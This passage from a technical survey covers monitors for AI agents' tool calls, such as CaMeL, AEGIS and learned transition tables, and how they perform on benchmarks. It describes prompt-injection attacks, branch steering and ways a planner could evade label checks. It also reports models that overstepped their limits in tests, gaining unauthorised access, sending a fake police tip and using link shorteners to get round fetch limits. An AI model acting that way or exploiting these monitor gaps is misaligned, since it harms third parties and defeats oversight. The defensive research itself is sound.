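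A CFI circuit gets complete mediation with little extra work, because a processor cannot execute an instruction without using the program counter. An agent has no equivalent of the program counter, and it may reach the outside through a tool, a program it has written, or a network connection left open by mistake.

Wu and colleagues treat complete mediation as a property of the deployment, so studying the decision rule cannot establish it, even if the rule is correct. Their specification covers how a system should decide whether to allow an action and how it should turn approval into a permission that works only for that action. The permission controls real effects only if the action is impossible without it and the deployment excludes other routes or governs them separately.

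The owner of the invoice agent could meet this condition by keeping the bank's password in the payment tool, behind the monitor and off the machine where the agent runs. A script the agent wrote might then reach the bank's server, but it could not log in. This is safer than trying to recognise every script that might make a payment.

Owners can be wrong about which routes exist. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A monitor covers only the routes its designers know about, and this one was not supposed to exist. Anthropic later reviewed records of recent tests and found errors in how it had set up its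 sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. Models had used some of these errors, but without compromising any outside system. Anyone who relies on a monitor therefore needs to search for open routes from inside the agent's environment, and to repeat the search when the environment changes.

### One name for unlimited behaviour

Complete mediation guarantees that every call passes through the monitor, but a call's name may indicate very little about what the call does. A shell tool runs a line of text as a command, which can list the files in a folder, delete them, or download another program and start it. A code interpreter likewise runs text as a program. A browser can display a page, buy something or submit a form.

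A monitor that identifies actions only by tool name cannot distinguish a harmless database query from a destructive one. In an example from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, but injected text makes the model call the database tool with a command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. If the monitor's table of allowed transitions lets one database call follow another, which the agent needs to run two queries, it also allows the deletion.

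CFI assumes that the processor does not execute data as code, but a shell tool is designed to run text as code. Even in a detailed graph of tool calls, the shell is a single node, and the text passed to it can contain a whole program. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, starting from a request to summarise a web page. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed.

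An agent can also misuse a broad tool when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a number of such cases into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages.

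Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a police department an invented tip about a murder. In another, models filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

A monitor that checked only tool names could hardly have prevented the false tip. Submitting a form to the police is the same kind of action as signing up for a newsletter, so a table that permits one permits the other. Simple limits on arguments are also weak, as the link shorteners show. The fetching tool limited the length of web addresses, so the models gave it short addresses that met the limit but redirected to pages whose own addresses were too long.

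Most of these cases were discovered after the actions had taken effect, in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The new tools blocked every case in the report. Anthropic did not publish how many runs it examined or how often the behaviour occurred, so we cannot estimate from these cases how many violations a monitor would face.

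Designers can reduce the problem by replacing a broad tool with several narrow ones. Instead of a tool that runs any database command, the agent might get one that returns the reviews of a given product, with the harness writing the command. Each narrow tool then has its own row and column in the transition table. Narrow tools also need careful design. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic's chat product lets the model fetch only the exact web addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. This restriction is meant to stop the model from leaking private information by writing it into an address. Willison admired the design, but another researcher, Ayush Paul, found a flaw in it.

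Some agents need a broad tool, such as a shell for a coding agent. The designer can run the shell on a separate machine with no passwords and no network connection. Commands on that machine have no effect outside it, so the monitor can ignore them and treat only the export of the finished program as an action. This keeps the list of actions short, although someone still has to decide whether the exported program is safe to run.

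### An interceptor that reads the arguments

A monitor can also inspect what is inside the call. Yuan and colleagues released AEGIS in March 2026 to do this for 14 common agent frameworks. It modifies the software library the agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, AEGIS suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway.

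The gateway first extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as commands that tamper with a database, paths to files that hold passwords, and phrases typical of prompt injection. Finally, it applies the owner's policies and decides whether to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review. If the call is held, the agent stops and waits up to five minutes for an answer.

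Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them before they ran. Some attacks nested the harmful text to evade inspection. AEGIS found the text at depths of 9 and 20. At depth 50 it could not read the whole call, so it treated the call as suspicious. AEGIS also refused six of 500 legitimate calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries with the word OR in a condition, which resembles a common form of attack.

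The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The median delay would be far too slow for a processor, at about eight million cycles at 1 GHz. But a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the check adds less than 1% to the wait. The timing constraints that shaped the circuits of Arora and Parisi and their colleagues mostly don't apply to tool calls, so there is time for much more elaborate checks.

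The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than the delay. Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from documented techniques, which a list of patterns is good at recognising, and they acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. It would probably have missed the false police tip, which consisted of ordinary sentences and gave no name or contact details. The patterns also apply to one call at a time, so they can't distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one.

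A false refusal rate of 1.2% per call can become a serious nuisance over a whole task. If false refusals were independent, about 21% of runs with 20 calls would have at least one. In practice, false refusals would be concentrated in agents that send many database queries. An owner can make exceptions for particular tools.

AEGIS intercepts only calls that pass through the modified library, so it does not provide complete mediation by itself. Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass the library, such as a direct request to a tool. An agent with a shell could run a script that makes such a request.

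### A transition table for the invoice agent

The invoice agent is simple enough to monitor by the names of its actions. It has no shell or browser, its six actions are its only routes to the outside, and the payment tool holds the bank password. This design largely meets the conditions for a small circuit, because there are few events and the agent cannot hide them.

The transition table has a row for each possible last action and a column for each possible next one. It has six columns but seven rows, because the agent's first action follows no other and uses an extra row named "Start". Each of the 42 entries is one bit, and the monitor permits the step if that bit is 1.

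| Last action | Read file | Get balance | Ask approval | Send money | Send email | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get balance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask approval | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Send money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Send email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the entries are 1. The agent must begin by reading a file and may read several. It then gets the balance and asks for approval. It can ask again, for instance if the person wants a correction, and it can stop if the person says no. After approval it may make several payments, then it sends an email to confirm them and stops.

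The monitor only has to store the last action it permitted, which takes three bits. Rows are numbered from 0 to 6 and columns from 0 to 5, so the entry for a given pair is at position 6 × row + column. A normal run might be read, read, balance, approval, money, email, stop. When the agent requests the payment, the monitor checks row 3 (approval) and column 3 (money), finds a 1 at position 21 and forwards the call to the bank.

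Suppose the second file is the invoice with the hidden text, and the model tries to pay the attacker immediately after reading it. The last action is "read file", which is row 1, and the next is "send money", which is column 3. The entry at position 9 is 0, so the monitor blocks the request before it reaches the bank. The monitor does this without reading the invoice or recognising the attack, and it would block the same step if the model had made a mistake.

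A better-informed attacker could write text that tells the agent to get the balance and ask for approval first. The table permits that sequence, but the person asked for approval may notice the unfamiliar account. The protection depends on that person. The table covers only the agent's request, because the answer comes back as an observation and is not one of the six actions.

The table also causes false refusals. If an invoice is illegible, a sensible agent might email the supplier for a better copy, but the entry for sending an email after reading a file is 0. Changing it to 1 would make the agent more useful, but a planted instruction could then make the agent email a file's contents to a stranger.

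Adding a shell would do more damage than any of these single changes. The table would grow to eight rows and seven columns, or 56 bits, and would still fit easily in a small circuit. But suppose the shell's machine held the bank password, and the owner allowed a shell command after reading a file so that the agent could convert documents. The model could then read the attacker's invoice and pay it with a shell command. The entry that forbids "send money" after "read file" would still be 0, but the monitor would not check it because it would see the payment only as a shell command.

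## Deriving the permitted actions from the user's request

The transition table for the invoice agent is the same for every task, so it has to permit anything that some task might need. A system can be stricter if it makes a new list of permitted actions for each request, since a task such as paying one invoice needs few of the agent's abilities. The request also arrives before the agent has read any outside text. If the system turns the request into a plan before the agent reads such text, and then permits only the actions in that plan, an attacker's text arrives too late to change it.

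This is how *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, defines agent CFI. The agent stays within a plan based only on trusted information, and untrusted text can choose among the plan's branches but cannot add one. Like the policy of Abadi and colleagues, the definition sets no standard for the content of the plan. A plan to pay every invoice without asking anyone satisfies the definition, as long as no untrusted text influenced the plan.

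### How CaMeL runs a task

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It uses two language models, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an amount, but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results, which the planning model never sees.

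Suppose a user asks the invoice agent to pay the invoice in a certain file, if the company can afford it and the user approves. The planning model might write this:

```
text    = read_file("march.pdf")
invoice = extract(text, "account and amount")
if get_balance() >= invoice.amount:
    if ask_approval(invoice) == "yes":
        send_money(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The interpreter reads the file, and `extract` passes its text to the quarantined model. Hidden instructions in the file may fool that model, but the interpreter treats whatever the model returns as an account and an amount, so the attacker can only falsify those two values. A false amount can determine whether the program reaches the approval request, but it cannot cause a payment before that request because the program has no such path.

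A false account number is still dangerous, and CaMeL uses argument policies to deal with it. The interpreter labels every value with its *Sources*, where it came from, and its *Readers*, who may see it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". In one banking example, the policy denies a password change unless the new password came from the user. Another policy might deny an email containing the bank balance if any recipient isn't among the balance's permitted readers.

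For `send_money`, the owner could require that the account number come from a trusted source. This would stop the attacker, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice, whose account number comes from the same untrusted file. The user could avoid the refusal by typing the account number into the request, but the agent would then save the user less work.

### Benchmark results and reruns

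Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and kept comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the two injections that succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a document directed, a case that CaMeL's designers place outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

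Later reruns of CaMeL confirm its security but not its task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on the released software succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) also ran the 97 tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 tasks the plan ran but did not do what the user had asked. Another 17 were false refusals, in which both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it blocked the plan although there was no attack.

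Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with the argument policies on and off. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs with each of two models. That is about half as many as with the policies off, so the policies account for much of the loss in completed tasks. The three reruns used different models and set-ups, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

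Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that a plan stops by itself from those that need a policy. The banking tests pair each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls that the attacker needs, so CFI alone gives no protection.

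Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can include an explicit instruction to treat an untrusted value as trusted. It completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies enabled. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels could not distinguish the attacker's request from the original, because both came from the file the user had named.

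### Planning without seeing the installed apps

Under the definition of agent CFI, tool descriptions are trusted. This is reasonable when the agent's owner wrote the tools, but some assistants let users install apps from outside developers. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues tested a hostile description by giving an earlier system, IsolateGPT, two apps that calculate taxi fares. One app's description included an instruction to leave out the competing app, and the planning model followed it.

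ACE, presented at a security conference in February 2026, plans in two stages. The abstract planner receives the user's request and, if needed, some trusted background, but no information about the installed apps. It writes a program that calls hypothetical apps, each with a name, a description and fixed input and output types. For a request to summarise a file, these might be a document loader and a text summariser. The programming language has conditions and simple loops but leaves out features that would make a program hard to analyse.

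The concrete planner then finds an installed app for each invented one. It discards apps whose descriptions are too different, and a language model judges whether each remaining app could do the job. The model judges each pair of invented and installed apps separately, so one app's description cannot influence how the model judges another. Before anything runs, ordinary software traces where data would flow and rejects any combination that breaks the user's rules, such as one that sends financial data to an app cleared only for personal data. Each app then runs in its own container, an isolated environment with few privileges.

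A hostile app can still be matched to a step and do that step badly, but it cannot add steps, because the program existed before anyone read the app's description.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks through the output of apps, ACE never ran the attacker's app. On a second benchmark, it ran the attacker's app three times in 2,000 trials, but each time the app suited the user's request and the planted text played no part. ACE ran an app that the task needed in 60 to 85% of the InjecAgent cases, depending on the models. These benchmarks simulate the apps and do not check whether the answer is right. On a harder set of tool-use tasks that does check answers, ACE with GPT-4.1 got 80 to 95% right, depending on the type of task. It took 12 to 21 seconds per request on average and cost at most 27 cents.

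Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their data-flow check, because Python's behaviour is too complex for them to prove one.

### Why secure agents can form an insecure system

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. A parent agent takes the user's request and calls specialised child agents as tools, and each child treats the parent's message as its user's instruction.

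Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of this kind from three CaMeL agents without argument policies. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a messaging service. The applicant database contained a planted instruction, but the database agent and the parent agent both handled it as data, and it did not change their plans. The parent then included the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the message as an instruction. The notification agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though every agent stayed within its own plan.

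Ordinary CFI avoids this weakness because a function's control-flow graph exists before anyone calls the function. A CaMeL agent writes its graph when it is called, using the message that came with the call.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem is general for systems in which the agents form a tree, with one parent for each child. They make two assumptions about what users can ask for:

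- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call one and then pass the other something that depends on the result. The two may be the same tool, and either may be a child agent.

A system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data does not satisfy CFI, even if every agent does. An agent with such a tool has a child or a parent. If it has a child, some instruction makes it call the tool and then send the child a message that depends on the result, so the child's plan depends on untrusted data. If it has only a parent, the parent can ask it for the tool's result and then call it again with a message that depends on that result, so the agent's plan for the second call depends on untrusted data.

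The assumptions are mild, since people build such systems to pass results from one agent to another. The theorem shows only that at least one request makes the system vulnerable, so attacks may still be rare in practice. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and defence, again without argument policies.

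| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-agent CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents crossed from one agent to another as an instruction. The multi-agent version prevents this by splitting each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The child agent's planning model reads the message but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, which makes the theorem's second assumption false. It also keeps the labels on the variables, so argument policies still work across agents.

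The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of security against a determined attacker. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have beaten all the leading models in large public tests. The design is better evidence because it keeps untrusted text away from every planning model, whatever the text contains, provided that the interpreter tracks it correctly.

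### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

Most of the legitimate tasks that failed in these tests failed because the agent had committed to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan already allowed for it. The planning model also needs the exact format of each tool's output, because it writes code to handle results it never receives. The researchers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions. In some runs, a child agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, which the parent's program then used.

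Stronger models lose less of their ability to complete legitimate tasks. With a CaMeL plan in each agent and no policies, GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 78% to 38%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 87% to 73%. The multi-agent version reduced these rates further, to 25% and 66%. On a second benchmark, covering industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's rate fell only from 88% to 82% with a plan in each agent and to 80% with the multi-agent version.

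Planning ahead is hardest for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because an unexpected window may appear at any moment. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write branches for as many of these situations as it could predict. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that did not run. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the restriction, the restricted agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

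Adding branches makes the agent more useful but gives an attacker more branches to steer it into. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. Their plans included a branch for dismissing cookie notices. Even with CFI in place, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click on it and go to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but some version of the attack got past each check.

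A more recent defence, COBRA, gives each branch its own list of permitted tools and destinations before the run starts. If a condition in the plan can rest only on something untrusted, COBRA first asks the user for clarification, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). A click on a disguised advertisement would fail if the branch did not permit the site it leads to. The planner must still predict which sites a legitimate task will need.

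### A plan written by a model

CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary software, so it meets the definition of a monitor as a component that is not trained. But a trained model generates the plan that the interpreter enforces, so the actions it permits still depend on learned behavior.

Abadi and colleagues used a short inspection to check the output of their complicated rewriting tool against the control-flow graph, so they did not have to trust the tool. CaMeL has no such inspection. Its plan serves as the graph, so the plan would have to be checked against the user's intention, which exists only as a sentence that no simple program can compare with the plan.

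CaMeL still guarantees that text in a file or web page does not reach the planning model. The planning model may make mistakes, but an attacker cannot cause them through material the agent reads during the task. This protection depends on the user's request containing no text from an attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of the design's gaps. If a user pastes an email into the request, the planning model reads the email's text directly.

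In tests by Garby and colleagues, one mistake removed the protection altogether. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, and the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and had a branch for every tool. This plan met the definition of agent CFI because it came from the user's request and the file only chose among existing branches. In practice it permitted everything, like a harness with one call that can reach every tool. With the argument policies off, attacks succeeded in two trials.

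A plan can also leave out a safeguard. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with an agent that responds to security alerts and can cut a computer off from the network. In one request, the user claimed to be short of time and told the agent to skip the required approval. The planning model left the approval out of its plan, and CaMeL's policies allowed the calls because each was acceptable by itself.

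Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine with a state for each step, and records in each state which tools the plan has already called. A standard verification program then tests every path against rules that people wrote beforehand, such as "no isolation without an earlier request for approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries again. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote by hand, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The gap was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express. In four other tests, CaMeLoT also caught the unsafe plans that a model had written. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

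A badly motivated planner is a harder case because it can cause harm without an attacker. It could write an account number it chose directly into the plan. CaMeLoT labels values written into the plan as trusted, so a policy that blocks an account number from an invoice would accept this one. The planner could also exploit a gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's labels, using code that an honest planner would have little reason to write. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so the interpreter does not label it as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then email the variable to anyone.

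Some protection does not depend on the planner. Garby and colleagues proved that in their system, which closes this gap, even a plan from a fully compromised model can use only the tools available to it and must pass their label checks. This guarantee requires the developer to have labelled the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool, and it is weaker if the plan may declare untrusted values trusted. Such checks can keep secret data from outsiders, but they would stop a payment to an account the planner invented only if a separate rule limited which accounts may receive money.

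The planner must also write its plan before it receives any results, so a person can read the plan before it runs. Reading the plan is realistic for the five-line invoice program above, but much less so for the computer-use plans, which averaged 213 lines.

For the invoice agent, software could check each new plan against the previous section's transition table before it runs and reject any plan with a forbidden path, such as one that skips the approval step. The table would have to come from a source other than the planner. A circuit could then enforce the order of calls while the plan runs. CaMeLoT's state machine for a plan with three calls had five states, and DExIE's largest had 512, so the circuit should have enough space. It would need a new state machine for every request, and it would have to accept either branch at each condition because it could not evaluate the condition.

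## Learning the permitted sequences from recorded runs

A plan made from the user's request has to anticipate what the agent will find. A table learned from earlier runs avoids this problem, because those runs already include what the agent did when a file was missing or a web page looked different. Abadi and colleagues called this method profiling, and it tends to refuse rare but legitimate paths. With an agent, someone must also decide which recorded runs were legitimate.

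### Profiles of Unix programs

The method is older than CFI. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tried it on programs that run with administrator privileges, chiefly the email delivery program sendmail. They recorded the operating-system calls each program made in normal use, but not their arguments. Because a whole run rarely repeats an earlier one exactly, they stored only the short-range order. They moved a window along the recording and built a profile of which calls appeared one place after a given call, two places after it, and so on.

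In their example, a normal run makes eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. The profile records which calls follow each call one, two or three places later. If a later run differs only in having open instead of mmap as its fourth call, four of its pairs are missing from the profile, such as read followed by open two places later. A run of eight calls has 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 22%. A profile that recorded only the next call would be the same kind of table as the one for the invoice agent.

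Forrest and colleagues profiled sendmail by sending it 112 messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding. The program made over 1.5 million calls, but the profile had about 1,500 entries with a window of six calls. In a shorter sample, almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3% with a window of 11 calls. The researchers did not set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms on a working mail server.

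The attack with the lowest mismatch rate misused an existing feature. Older installations of sendmail accepted mail for an address called "decode", unpacked the message and wrote the result to a file the sender named. The program did roughly what its developers built it to do, as an agent does when planted text makes it send an ordinary email to the wrong person.

Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most programs' code doesn't change and makes its operating-system calls at fixed places. A profile therefore records the program's control-flow graph indirectly and incompletely. In 2001, Wagner and Dean derived the model from the program's source code instead. Like Abadi and colleagues' graph, such a model avoids false alarms if the analysis misses nothing, but it permits some call sequences that the program never makes. The designer of an agent monitor can't use this method,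 because a language model has no source code to analyse in this way.

A year later, Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that a sophisticated attacker can disguise an intrusion as normal behaviour, and they broke one published monitor this way. The attacker looks for a permitted sequence that achieves the harmful goal. If one exists, a more accurate profile of normal behaviour will not stop the attack. The search is easier when the monitor ignores arguments, because it then treats opening a password file and opening a mail file as the same event.

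### How regular agent runs are

A language model has no fixed places in its code where it must call a tool. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The prompts were identical and both answers were correct, but the agent used different sequences of tools. If such variation had no limit, a learned table would never stop growing.

In practice, the tables are small. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built them from 12 public collections of agent runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. Each table has one state for every kind of event and one for the start, so it has the same form as the seven-row table for the invoice agent. It permits one event to immediately follow another if that happened in the recorded runs, but the method discards a transition that occurred only once, unless it was the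 only way to continue from that state.

The resulting tables had between 7 and 43 states. The largest, with 43 rows and 42 columns, would need 1,806 bits, or about 226 bytes. On held-out runs, the tables accepted an average of at least 99.7% of steps in every collection, and in most collections the average rounded to 100.0%. Cho and colleagues attribute this regularity more to the tools, tasks and prompts than to the model. An agent may take different routes through a task, but it mostly combines the same short steps.

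A table that permitted everything would accept 100% of steps, so Cho and colleagues also tested what their tables reject. The tables rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of sequences made by shuffling real runs, but attackers have no reason to act at random. In a more relevant test, the researchers removed a single step from a real run, as an attacker would to avoid an approval. The tables rejected 61% to 98% of these shortened runs, depending on the collection. Some of the accepted runs were probably harmless, since an agent that reads two files instead of three is still behaving normally.

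Whether a table accepted a run also gave almost no information about whether the run had succeeded. The recordings included failed runs, so the agents' common mistakes became permitted transitions. Cho and colleagues could predict failure much better from statistics such as how often a run returned to the same state, but this requires a threshold, whereas a transition missing from the table is a definite mismatch.

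Removing the failed runs would help, but it would not show which unrecorded sequences are permitted. Gold proved in 1967 that examples of permitted sequences are not enough, in general, to identify the full set, even with an endless supply. If a table permits too much, no legitimate run will reveal the error. Every learning method therefore needs an assumption about the sequences missing from the recordings. Using a table of adjacent events means assuming that an agent may combine steps it has used before in any order, as long as each adjacent pair appears in a recorded run.

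The number of runs required depends on the rarest transition that matters. Suppose a table should contain 51 transitions, as in one of the coding collections, and each occurs in at least 1% of runs. The chance that *N* independent runs all miss a given transition is at most 0.99 to the power *N*, which is less than e^(−0.01*N*). The chance that they miss at least one of the 51 is therefore less than 51 × e^(−0.01*N*), and about 693 runs are enough to bring this below 5%. With only 60 runs, the chance of missing a transition that occurs in 1% of runs is 55%.

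### Sixty runs per application

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns a policy for each of two applications. One application researches a topic on the web and in local files and emails a summary. The other diagnoses simulated computer faults. The researchers wrote 100 legitimate requests for each application. They used 60 to learn the policy and kept 40 for testing, together with 10 requests that the monitor should stop.

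AgentGuardian's graph has an edge from one tool to another if the second tool directly followed the first in at least one of the 60 runs. A policy can also require a longer history. In one example, an agent may search the web only after listing the files in a folder and reading at least one of them.

The same runs also supply rules for arguments. AgentGuardian turns each recorded call into 150 numbers that represent its text, size and timing, and groups similar calls. For each group, it sets ranges for quantities such as processing time, and looks for shared beginnings and endings in the text. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges the draft text patterns into a shorter set. The model writes part of the policy this way, but a person can read the policy before ordinary software enforces it.

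Reading it is worthwhile. Abaev and colleagues print this pattern for the paths of files that one agent may read:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and `[^\s]*` stands for any characters except spaces. According to the caption, the pattern limits the agent to text files in the Cars and AI folders, and within the AI folder to names that start with "ai" and end with "-2025". But the third alternative names no folder, so as printed it accepts any path that starts with `./`, contains no spaces and ends in `.txt`, which makes the other two alternatives redundant. `./Payroll/salaries.txt` would pass, and so would `./../../secrets.txt`, in which each `..` moves up one folder.

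Adding recorded runs makes the policy's graph more permissive, because each run can add edges but never remove them. It made the text patterns in the policy stricter, however, because the software found more structure when it had more examples. AgentGuardian's pattern for written files accepted any text when it was learned from 10 runs, and was much narrower when learned from 60.

| Application | Violations missed | Legitimate runs wrongly refused | Legitimate runs stopped after a model error |
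|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Both | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

With so few violations, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 1% to 32%, so the monitor could be excellent or could miss almost a third of violations. Some of the violations were also easy to recognise. One request gave an email address with two @ signs, and another asked for help with a slow computer but included an encoded command to run. The published examples contain no attempt to imitate the learned behaviour.

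Half of the eight false refusals came from unusually long inputs or processing times, although Abaev and colleagues had already allowed most quantities to reach twice their learned limit. The other half came from legitimate sequences that differed from the recorded ones, which is consistent with the sample-size calculation. The last column of the table counts cases where the agent's model made a mistake, such as requesting a file that did not exist. Stopping those runs may have been right, but users with legitimate requests would have had 14 of 80 runs interrupted.

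### Learning from attacks as well

AgentGuardian learns only from runs that its owner assumes are legitimate. Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and colleagues, also learns from recorded attacks. Its March 2026 version used 6,733 runs of four agents, for banking, Slack, travel and office work. It sorts the paths in these runs into three graphs: benign, adversarial and ambiguous. A path is ambiguous if it occurs in both legitimate runs and attacks.

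The monitor allows benign paths and blocks adversarial ones. For an ambiguous or unfamiliar path, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request. The model receives the request, the tool descriptions and the sequence of calls, but no retrieved text, so instructions planted in that text cannot reach it directly.

Sequeira and colleagues varied the coverage, which is the share of the collected behaviour that the graphs included. Raising coverage from 50% to 100% increased the share of legitimate runs that Agent-Sentry allowed from 79.55% to 94.61%, but also increased the share of attacks that succeeded from 7.49% to 9.46%.

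The test set included the runs used to build the graphs. At full coverage that was every test run, so 94.61% measures how well the system handles familiar behaviour. The result at 50% coverage is more informative about new behaviour. If half of the test runs were new at that point, and the familiar half did as well as at full coverage, only about 64% of the new legitimate runs got through.

Even at full coverage, the graphs alone left 61.56% of the banking runs and 70.07% of the Slack runs undecided. A legitimate payment and a fraudulent one often follow the same path, so recording more of both does not help tell them apart. The language model therefore had to decide most of the runs from these two agents.

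Sequeira and colleagues also tested the judge without the graphs. It allowed 90.96% of legitimate runs, and 19.00% of attacks succeeded. Adding the graphs halved the attack success rate and allowed slightly more legitimate runs, so the learned paths were useful even though they decided only a minority of the banking and Slack cases. With the judge alone, attacks succeeded most often against those two agents, at 26.96% for banking and 28.20% for Slack.

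A separate comparison used the AgentDojo benchmark and included CaMeL as well as Progent, a system that enforces written rules about tool calls.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.32% | 47.69% | 4.03 s |
| Agent-Sentry | 76.30% | 3.70% | 7.89 s |
| Progent | 73.20% | 5.41% | 4.26 s |
| CaMeL | 37.11% | 0.00% | 26.60 s |

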